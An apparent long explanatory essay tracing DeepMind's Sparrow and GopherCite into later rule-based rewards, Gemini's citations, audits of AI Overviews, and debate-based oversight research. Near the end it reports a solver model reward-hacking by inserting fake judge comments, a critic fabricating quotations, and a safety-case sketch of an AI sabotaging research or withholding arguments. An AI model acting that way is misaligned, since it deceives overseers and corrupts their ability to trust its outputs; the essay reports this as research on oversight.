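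There is better evidence of a link to Sparrow at OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, discuss Sparrow by name as earlier work that trained a separate model to detect broken rules. They broke each desired behaviour into small statements that are easy to check, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply judges the user". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of a reply, and the training procedure adds the results to the ordinary reward:

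$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{preference}} + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the estimated probability of statement $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. For a request the model should refuse politely, an apology might have a positive weight and a judgemental remark a negative one. The researchers fitted the weights so that good replies would score higher than bad ones.

| | Sparrow's rule model | ShieldGemma | OpenAI's rule-based rewards |
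|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | a conversation and a rule | a message or reply and a policy | a reply and a short statement about it |
| Learned from | people who had tried to break the rule | human ratings of mostly machine-written examples | written instructions, tuned on a small set of human ratings |
| Used for | choosing replies and training | blocking requests and replies | training |

OpenAI's formula avoids the dilution that affected Sparrow's choice of replies, because a violation lowers a weighted sum by the same amount however many rules there are. If a judgemental remark has a weight of −3, a reply that certainly contains one loses 3 points whether the list has two statements or two hundred.

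Mu and colleagues also wanted to avoid collecting human ratings on Sparrow's scale. Such ratings are slow to gather and go out of date when a company changes its policy. With a language model as the judge, developers can rewrite the instruction and train again. But if that model misinterprets the rule, the error affects every reply it grades, and developers have far fewer human judgements to help them notice it.

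## How Google's assistants cite sources, and how often the sources support them

Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), names GopherCite in connection with citations. This reference is the clearest written link between DeepMind's 2022 systems and the models behind Google's products. Google credited Anthropic for the written policies in Gemini's training.

### What Google trained Gemini to do

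To reduce hallucination, the Gemini researchers trained for three behaviours. When a user asks for a response based on a supplied text, Gemini should stay as close to that text as it can. When a user asks for facts without supplying a source, Gemini should not invent them, even in a speech or other creative writing. When it cannot answer because the question rests on a false premise or the supplied text lacks the answer, it should say so.

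The researchers call the first of these attribution. Their examples include summarising a source, answering questions about a book, turning part of a meeting transcript into an email, and "generating fine-grained citations given a question and provided snippets", which they liken to the work in the GopherCite paper and a 2023 paper by Peng and colleagues.

That task is close to what GopherCite's model did once a program had found a web page for it. But "akin to" means only that the two are similar. The researchers did not say they had reused GopherCite's data, reward model or format, or that Gemini's citations had to contain the source's exact words. The reference is still better evidence of influence than similarity alone, because Google's researchers chose GopherCite to illustrate a behaviour they were training.

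Google fine-tuned Gemini on examples of the three behaviours and then used RLHF, with a reward model that scored helpfulness, factuality and safety separately. To measure the effect, it compared the finished Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model, with a version trained to follow instructions but not specifically for factuality.

| Test | Without factuality training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate responses to factual questions | 7.9% | 3.4% |
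| Responses attributable to the supplied source | 40.2% | 59.7% |
| Correct hedging on unanswerable questions | 0% | 69.3% |

The researchers describe a 50% increase in attribution, which is relative to the starting score and amounts to 19.5 percentage points. Two in five responses still failed. The prompts in this test covered a variety of tasks, so the score doesn't show how well Gemini cited. It also can't be compared with GopherCite's 80%, because GopherCite found its own pages and showed the best of 64 attempts. The Gemini researchers left search and other tools out of these tests. Citing the GopherCite paper a second time, they wrote that such tools could "purportedly" improve factuality.

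Gemini Pro also learned to write refusals itself, whereas GopherCite relied on a threshold outside the model.

### Google's own research on attribution

The attribution score in the table comes from a standard that Google researchers developed separately from GopherCite. Rashkin and colleagues first published it as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) in December 2021, three months before the GopherCite paper. A rater first checks that a statement makes sense on its own, then puts "according to the source" in front of it and judges whether the result is true. For example, "According to the Wikipedia article, Scooby-Doo is a Great Dane" passes if the article says so.

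AIS is narrower than GopherCite's test of support, which required raters to be convinced that the answer was true. The statement "According to this page, Red Bull gives you wings" could pass AIS if the page repeats the slogan without comment. A high AIS score therefore means that a model reports its sources faithfully, whether or not they are right.

In October 2022 Gao and colleagues, also mostly at Google, published RARR, a method for adding sources to text that a model has already written. GopherCite, by contrast, was given a page before it started writing. In RARR, a language model turns the text into questions, a program searches the web for each one, and a model compares the results with the text. Where they disagree, a model edits the text, changing as little as possible. The output is a revised text with a list of the evidence for it.

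These papers cast some doubt on the claim that Gemini's citations descend from GopherCite. The Gemini researchers took their definition of a faithful response and their way of measuring it from AIS, and mentioned GopherCite for one of several tasks. Google would probably have trained Gemini to keep to its sources even if DeepMind had never built GopherCite.

### From the answer to the link

When Bard launched in 2023, it showed no source for most of its answers. Google said that Bard would cite a web page if it quoted the page at length. This addressed copying more than accuracy, because an answer in Bard's own words could still come without a link.

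Google later added a "Double-check response" button. According to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a set of design examples, pressing the button makes the software search Google, evaluate the statements in the response and highlight some of them in green or orange. Green means that the search found similar content, and orange means that it found something different or nothing relevant.

Like RARR, the button looks for evidence after the answer is written, but it marks doubtful statements and leaves the user to correct them. It also measures similarity, so it could highlight a common misconception in green because many pages repeat it. The page it finds may not be the source of the answer. Google explains in its overview of the Gemini app that language models can "create the impression of retrieving information" but are not databases.

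The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.0 as Google's first model family trained to call tools such as Google Search directly, so that it could write precise queries and combine the results into an answer with sources. Sparrow also wrote its own queries in 2022, but so did LaMDA, so the similarity is weak evidence of a link between Gemini and Sparrow.

Software developers can get the same ability through the Gemini API, the service that lets their programs use Google's models. Google calls this feature grounding with Google Search. If a user asks how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics, it works roughly like this:

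1. The model decides that it needs to search and writes one or more queries.
2. Google Search runs them, and the model writes its answer from the results.
3. The service returns the answer together with the queries and a numbered list of source "chunks", each with a page's title and address.
4. It also returns a list that maps segments of the answer to chunks. One entry might link the words "Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics twice" to pages 1 and 3.
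5. The developer's program turns these entries into links beside the text.

GopherCite quoted its sources as evidence. In Google's format, each entry repeats text from the answer, so the reader has to open pages 1 and 3 to find out what they say about Lake Placid.

AI Overviews also rely on links. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, the Washington University researchers who ran the 55,393 searches, write that a custom Gemini model produces the summaries, working with Google's ranking system and its database of facts. The summaries link to pages that are supposed to support them. Some of these links contain a text fragment, a few words from the page that the browser uses to scroll to a particular passage and highlight it. These links are the closest that AI Overviews come to GopherCite's quotations.

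NotebookLM comes closer still. It answers questions about documents the user has uploaded, and its citations open the relevant passage. The table compares what readers see in each product with what GopherCite showed.

| System | What the reader sees | Source's exact words |
|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | a quotation beside the answer | yes, enforced while the model writes |
| Gemini app | links in the text or a side panel, on some answers | no |
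| Grounding in the Gemini API | links that the developer attaches to parts of the answer | no |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | links beside the answer | only after a click, if the link leads to a highlighted passage |
| Deep Research, which writes long reports from many searches | links to the pages used | no |
| NotebookLM | a passage from the user's document | yes, taken from the document |

None of these designs guarantees that the source supports the answer. Even GopherCite's constrained sampling guaranteed only that the quotation was genuine. Google doesn't promise that the links in the Gemini app support its answers either. On the help page *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, Google describes them as content that may be "related to parts of Gemini's response", and warns that some responses have no links.

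### Wrong answers

Audits of these products measure three different failures. If Gemini answers that Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics three times, the answer is wrong, whatever it links to. If it gives the correct number, two, but links to a page that doesn't mention it, the source doesn't support the answer. If it gives the correct number without a link, the source is missing. Headlines about AI errors often combine these failures.

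Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots mainly for wrong answers. From mid-July 2026 it put the same 22 questions to Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek every day for ten weeks, and published the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But several gave different answers to the same question on different days. Asked for the year England last won a major football trophy, they sometimes said 2025, which is right because of the women's team, and sometimes 2022.

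One of Gemini's mistakes would have been hard to catch by checking its sources. Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, and on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, but did not subtract the arrivals on 1 August itself. Both numbers were correct, so a link to the official statistics would have looked convincing. GopherCite could have supported this figure well only if some page had stated it.

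In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims that were circulating online, and found 39 major errors in the first five months. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. It linked to fake news articles as evidence, so its sources may well have supported the claim even though it was false.

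Unlike most audits, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares AI answers with ordinary search results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected that premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

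NPR then looked at how often each product left a false story completely unchallenged. Chatbots did better than lists of search results, while the AI summaries above search results did worse, although they too challenged most of the false stories. The test had only 30 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but it suggests that asking the Gemini app about a suspicious story may protect people better than reading the summary on a search page.

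### Links that do not support the answer

The most detailed evidence on citation support comes from Xu and colleagues. Their searches in March and April 2026 produced 7,583 AI Overviews, with a median of eight references. They used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. The table gives the results, with examples from the study.

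| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Supported less exactly | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (One page gave that time for 2025.) |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. (One page gave 2023.) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. (The pages described a loop around it without entering orbit.) |
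| Not mentioned | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival in 2026. |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims without proper support. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers could not read social media posts or YouTube videos. More than half of the contradicted or unmentioned claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages had supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Live information could also change before the researchers downloaded the cited page, so a temperature that an overview correctly took from Google's weather data might not match the one on the page.

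The method was also generous in counting a claim as supported if any of the cited pages backed it up, even a page that Google had not placed next to the claim. An average overview had about 13 claims and eight references, so a reader checking every claim against every page would have to make about 100 comparisons.

The automated checker seems to have worked well. Two people independently judged 100 of its verdicts, 20 from each category. After settling their disagreements, they agreed with the checker in 98 cases, and in the other two the checker was too lenient. The step that split overviews into claims missed about one fact in six, so the audit did not cover those facts.

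Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews that the researchers could check, and fewer than half of the claims had support in 2.7%. Health overviews did best, with 94.8% of claims supported, though there were only 74 such overviews. This is consistent with the Guardian's finding of harmful health advice, since that advice may have matched its sources.

A source's credibility was almost unrelated to whether it supported the claim, with a correlation of 0.045 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Citing more credible websites alone is therefore unlikely to reduce unsupported claims. Many of these errors seem to arise when the model writes the summary, and GopherCite's quotations were meant to make such errors visible.

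The study also tested Google's statement that AI Overviews show information backed up by top web results. On average, 29.8% of the sites an overview cited were not on the first page of results for the same search. Those sites had slightly higher credibility scores than the cited sites that were, so their absence from the first page is not a sign of poor sourcing.

### More accurate and harder to check

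The company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times by searching Google for 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews were right 85% of the time in late 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in early 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

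On its blog, Oumi also counted individual claims for the version with Gemini 3. It examined 4,876 claims from 1,609 overviews.

| | Supported by the links | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in overviews with the right answer | 63% | 29% |
| Claims in overviews with a wrong answer | 4% | 4% |

Only about 12% of the unsupported claims came from overviews with a wrong answer, compared with about 6% of the supported ones. A reader who finds that a link doesn't support a claim has therefore learned little about whether the overview is wrong. The main problem with a bad link is that the reader has to look elsewhere to confirm an answer that is probably right.

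Oumi found a third of claims unsupported, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. Much of the difference may come from the questions. Oumi used SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts that few pages mention, while Xu and colleagues used trending topics, which have plenty of recent coverage. The two groups also used different software to judge support. Their results are close when counted by overview instead of by claim. Xu and colleagues found at least one claim without proper support in 58% of overviews, and Oumi found that 56% of correct overviews lacked full support.

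Google replied that Oumi's study had "serious holes" and objected that SimpleQA itself contains errors, as TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reported. This is a reasonable objection to the accuracy figures, since a correct overview would be marked wrong if the answer key was wrong. It is a much weaker objection to the support figures, because the answer key isn't used to decide whether a linked page contains a claim. A better reason for caution is that Oumi judged support with its own model, HallOumi++, which it had not released, so outsiders could not easily check the verdicts. Oumi also develops software to detect hallucination, so it benefits from public concern about the problem.

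The Decoder's article doesn't explain why support fell while accuracy rose. Perhaps a more capable model answers more questions from memory, and the software then attaches pages on the same topic that lack the specific fact. GopherCite could also have answered from memory and found a quotation afterwards, but raters would have rejected an answer that its quotation did not support.

Research with other kinds of source has found a similar tension. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could link individual facts to evidence in material such as video. Gemini 3 Pro did this worse than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Pro inferred more complicated relationships and combined them into a coherent description, which created more opportunities for claims that the evidence did not support. Gemini 2.5 Flash often scored well by simply describing the video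 shot by shot. The researchers concluded that balancing attribution with accuracy is difficult.

### Missing and misleading sources

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study with the BBC in which Gemini did worst of the four assistants tested. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and judged the responses. The main sample contained 2,709 responses from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of them and at least a minor one in 81%.

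Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. In its press release, the EBU (2025) attributed this largely to poor sourcing, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of Gemini's answers were false. Across all four assistants, 20% of responses had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

This study counts several kinds of failure as sourcing problems. A guide that the EBU published with it distinguishes between invented sources or links, claims about sources that no one can verify, and crediting one outlet with another's reporting. A response could therefore fail on sourcing because it named the BBC without linking to an article, even if all its facts were right. That failure is still serious, because readers have no way to confirm the facts and the BBC may get the blame if they are wrong.

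The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they were judging how AI companies treat broadcasters' work, but they also had the expertise to notice when an assistant misreported a story. The figures are about a year old and describe earlier models. The BBC had run a similar test earlier in 2025, and the results improved somewhat between the two rounds.

In a March 2025 test for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism similarly concluded that all eight AI search engines they compared were bad at citing news.

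### What readers make of a citation

A bad citation does less harm if readers open the page and notice the error, but most readers probably don't open it. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Xu and colleagues cite similar evidence for Google, from a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users any more satisfied.

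Readers may instead judge an answer by the sources named beside it. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on which news organisations they cited. A familiar name is a sensible guide to a publisher's reliability, but it is almost no help in judging whether the summary matches the article, as the near-zero correlation in the AI Overviews study shows.

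In May 2026 Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, published a test of more than 3,100 questions about the news. It said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported that Forum AI had graded the answers with its own AI model, and that Google did not comment. Forum AI sees a need for outside evaluators like itself, so its claim about citations needs independent confirmation.

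The best evidence on how people respond to citations comes from *Search Arena* (2025). Miroyan, Wu and colleagues let visitors to a public website ask two anonymous AI systems with web search any question and vote for the better response. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, from users in 136 countries.

To find out what influenced the votes, the researchers extended the formula that reward models commonly use to predict a preference:

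$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the two AI systems. Each $z_k$ is the normalised difference between the responses in some feature, such as length or number of citations. The weight $\beta_k$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A weight of zero would mean the feature makes no difference.

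Responses won more often when they were longer (a weight of 0.334) and when they had more citations (0.209). For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model read each cited page and decide whether it supported the claim beside it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Between two equally strong systems, a one-unit lead in either kind would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradictory citations had no clear effect.

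People were also more likely to prefer responses that linked to technology sites, community blogs or social media, and less likely to prefer those that linked to Wikipedia. The researchers looked at some of the losing responses and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about recent events. So this result may have more to do with relevance than with trust.

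Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A response that makes more claims has more room for citations of every kind, and people may have voted for its detail rather than its links. The votes also reflect taste. Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Still, if people had been checking the links, responses with irrelevant ones should have lost some votes, and there is no sign that they did.

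GopherCite's raters behaved very differently, rejecting nearly all the correct answers that came with a random sentence as evidence. DeepMind had told them to judge the evidence and put the quotation on the screen. Visitors to Search Arena had a link instead, which nobody asked them to check. This suggests that people can judge evidence well when they can see it and are asked to judge it.

If a company trained a reward model on votes like those in Search Arena, the model would learn to score a response with irrelevant links almost as highly as one with good links. Reinforcement learning would then make links more common without making them more accurate, because it is easier to find a page on the right topic than one that contains the claim. It is unclear whether anything like this happened to Gemini. Google's 2023 report describes a separate factuality score in the reward model, which could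 have counteracted the problem, but the researchers did not explain whether that score depended on citations.

GopherCite's reward model had a more direct safeguard because it was also trained on raters' judgements of whether an answer was supported and plausible. An answer with an irrelevant quotation would have failed that test even if people liked it. Collecting such judgements was practical for an answer with one claim and one quotation, but a company would probably need software to do most of the checking for an AI Overview with 13 claims and eight links.

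## What became of the plan to help people supervise AI

DeepMind's plan in 2022 included using AI to help people check AI. Glaese and colleagues wrote that they had chosen dialogue as Sparrow's task partly to gain experience with dialogue as a method of supervision and to build software for it. They expected people to judge a model's behaviour by discussing it with other models, which could point out mistakes, supply sources and clear up misunderstandings. Geoffrey Irving saw GopherCite's quotations as evidence to use in these discussions.

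### Four authors and one reply

The Sparrow paper illustrates the idea with a conversation among its authors about one of Sparrow's replies. A user trying to trick Sparrow had asked for help finding a boyfriend who was "kind and caring, like you". Sparrow replied that it could not feel love, that the user was looking for a man, and that it was clearly not male.

One author asked the others whether this was a good reply. A second objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A third pointed out that the user had asked for a boyfriend and that Sparrow had assumed nothing more, and the second agreed. A fourth noted that Sparrow had said only that it was not male, which didn't make clear that it had no gender. In the end, they thought Sparrow had kept the first rule but might have broken a different one.

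These people had helped build Sparrow, yet one of them misread a short transcript. A paid rater working alone would have had nobody to correct the mistake. Glaese and colleagues suggested that subtle cases need several steps of discussion like this, and that a sufficiently capable model could supply the corrections. They also thought discussion could help when a quotation was out of context, because another participant could provide the missing context.

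The example shows only that people can correct one another. In 2022, the evidence that models could do the same was mixed. In one experiment, model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, but in another, explanations for and against an answer did not make people more accurate.

### Quotations at the end of an argument

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. In this method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. Each system therefore has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best way to win.

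In 2022 Irving explained to Filan, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, how GopherCite was relevant to debate. He pictured an argument as a tree whose branches end in "leaves", facts that a person can check. If the leaves can only be facts that everyone knows, debate works for few questions. It works for many more if the leaves can also be quotations from web pages, like those GopherCite provides.

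Suppose one system answers that Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics three times, in 1932, 1936 and 1980, and another answers that it has hosted them twice. The second system disputes 1936 and quotes a passage that lists only 1932 and 1980. The first must then find a passage that places the 1936 games in Lake Placid or drop the claim. The judge can follow the dispute by reading a sentence or two, without knowing any Olympic history.

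GopherCite could give only one quotation, and no opponent could reply to it. Irving planned to allow several quotations and let an opponent reply with its own. In the 2018 debate design, the human judge said nothing until the end, but Irving wanted a judge who had misunderstood something to be able to ask a question or say what they currently thought, so that the debaters could respond.

Irving also thought quotations could help raters apply their instructions. These grow long as researchers add difficult cases, and nobody can remember all of them. A model could quote the one instruction that applies to the answer being rated.

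DeepMind had not yet built a system for long debates with several rounds. Irving told Filan that most of the important uncertainties remained, including which versions of debate would work.

### Weak models judging stronger ones

Two years later, Google DeepMind ran a large test of debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models in place of human judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges included the weaker models Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine sets, covering subjects such as reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and science. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one.

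The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In direct answering, the judge gets no help. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it.

The reading questions came closest to Irving's plan for quotations. The debaters quoted passages from an article that the judge could not see. A program checked that each passage appeared in the article, much as GopherCite's software ensured that its quotations were exact. All the judges except Gemma 7B were more accurate after a debate than when they answered without the article. But every judge did best when it could read the article, so the quotations conveyed only part of its contents.

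Debate helped little when the judge had the same information as the debaters. On text questions without an article, GPT-3.5 as judge did somewhat better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not clearly improve, and Gemma 7B did worse than when it answered alone. This matters because people who need help supervising a very capable AI may lack its reasoning skill, not just access to a document.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but the researchers had made consultancy weak by assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have picked itself. With only a consultant, the judge tended to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge noticed wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more right ones.

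Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If that share is $q$, and the judge decides correctly with probability $a$ when the model is right and $b$ when it is wrong, then

$$\text{judge's accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

In an invented example, consultancy gives $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, and debate gives $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$. If the model is right 88% of the time, judges are correct 82% of the time with consultancy and 78% with debate. If the model is right half the time, those figures become 55% and 70%. An opponent is therefore most useful on questions where the model often fails, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

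*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares using an ordinary chatbot to consultancy, a setup in which a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer. It notes that in an earlier experiment with human judges, many errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. GopherCite's readers faced the same risk, because the model that gave the answer also picked the quotation.

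The other findings in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study were only mildly encouraging. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, but longer debates made no clear difference. Arguing for the truth was often easier, though the models had not trained for debate, and earlier training had taught them to be honest, which may have made them poor at defending a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) also reports that models persuaded judges best when they defended what they believed, although they sometimes produced more elaborate arguments for the opposite view.

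### Human judges with wrong beliefs

Glaese and colleagues had worried that good evidence might not be enough, because people often keep strong beliefs even when the evidence contradicts them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) later tested debate on people who began with such beliefs. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology. In one pair, the false statement was that American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft dealt only with exploratory research. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably pick that statement.

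The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

| What the human judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

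Debate clearly improved people's judgements, while a single adviser did not. But even after a debate, individual judges did only slightly better than the 50% they would have got by guessing between the two statements. The debate group also started about 10 points lower than the group with an adviser, which left it more room to improve. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so each comparison rests on far fewer people.

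The researchers ran the same kind of test on AI judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Using a panel of models did not reliably help. If these results hold more widely, a company could not assume that a method that works with human judges will also work with cheaper AI judges.

### Which kind of help made fact-checkers better

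Google DeepMind also studied a task much closer to that of GopherCite's raters. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict.

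The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised their accuracy to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave an accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone.

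The method resembles GopherCite's threshold, except that a low score hands the question to a person.

Jain and colleagues then tried to help people with the 280 difficult sentences. They gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output, while a tenth group worked without it. The table shows how accurate individual raters were when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What the raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
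|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | clearly worse than no help |
| All of that plus the AI's confidence | 84% | clearly worse than no help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | no clear change | no clear change |

The verdicts and reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no clear benefit overall. Researchers call this over-reliance. Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had warned that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Showing the confidence score did not prevent over-reliance, and a verdict with only a confidence score also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

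Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. They may have been useful in both cases because the AI could find a good passage and still misinterpret it. The software guaranteed that each quotation came from the page, but raters were warned in their instructions that a genuine quotation could still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

The debate format did significantly worse than quotations. Raters may have ignored the two opposing cases, which were long and included no back-and-forth. Carro and colleagues had used short arguments over several turns, and had compared people's answers with what they believed beforehand. Jain and colleagues set a harder standard because their unassisted raters could search the web. The two experiments suggest that debate can correct people's uninformed guesses but may add little when they can look things up.

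When the researchers collected more ratings with quotations and combined them with the AI's confident verdicts, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Part of this gain may come from practice, since many of the raters had done the task before. In a later round, unassisted raters scored 82.7% individually on the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

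GopherCite's design has some direct support, because evidence alone was the most useful thing an AI could give inexperienced raters. But this advantage disappeared within one series of experiments, so a company would have to keep testing whether its raters still benefit.

### Training a model against a critic

Irving planned to use debate for training, and Google DeepMind published its first results on that in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, a weakness of reinforcement learning in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, so its scores rise while its work gets worse.

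In the experiment, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems. The same model, under different instructions, then wrote a critique of each solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The rewards were

$$R_{\text{solver}} = \frac{v}{8}, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - \frac{v}{8}$$

where $v$ is the number of votes for the solver. With six votes the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge had no answer key, but the researchers used one to measure what was happening.

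Without a critic, the solver soon learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's accuracy fell even as its reward rose. With a critic, these tricks did not become dominant, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

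| How the solver trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between a fallible judge and an answer key:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The stability matters more than the small, two-point improvement. When a task has no answer key, researchers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

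The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the critic began making up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. A program could catch this by comparing each quotation with the text. The researchers instead let the solver reply, which made the judge more reliable, although the solver then began using capital letters and accusations.

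This is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, but it covers only mathematics, with an AI as the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect in subjects without a clear right answer, which are also the subjects where people would most need help.

### What a safety argument would still need

By then Irving had left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. With colleagues there, he examined what else would have to be true before anyone could rely on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. Their sketch makes four claims:

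1. Training has made the AI good at debate.
2. An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It remains honest while in use, because training continues.
4. The company uses it in a setting where a few errors cannot cause a disaster.

The first claim fails if the AI deliberately avoids some winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them. The second fails if a dishonest debater can win with an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw in time. Experiments with people had already shown this problem. In one proposed solution, one AI breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The rewards should make needless complexity a losing strategy.

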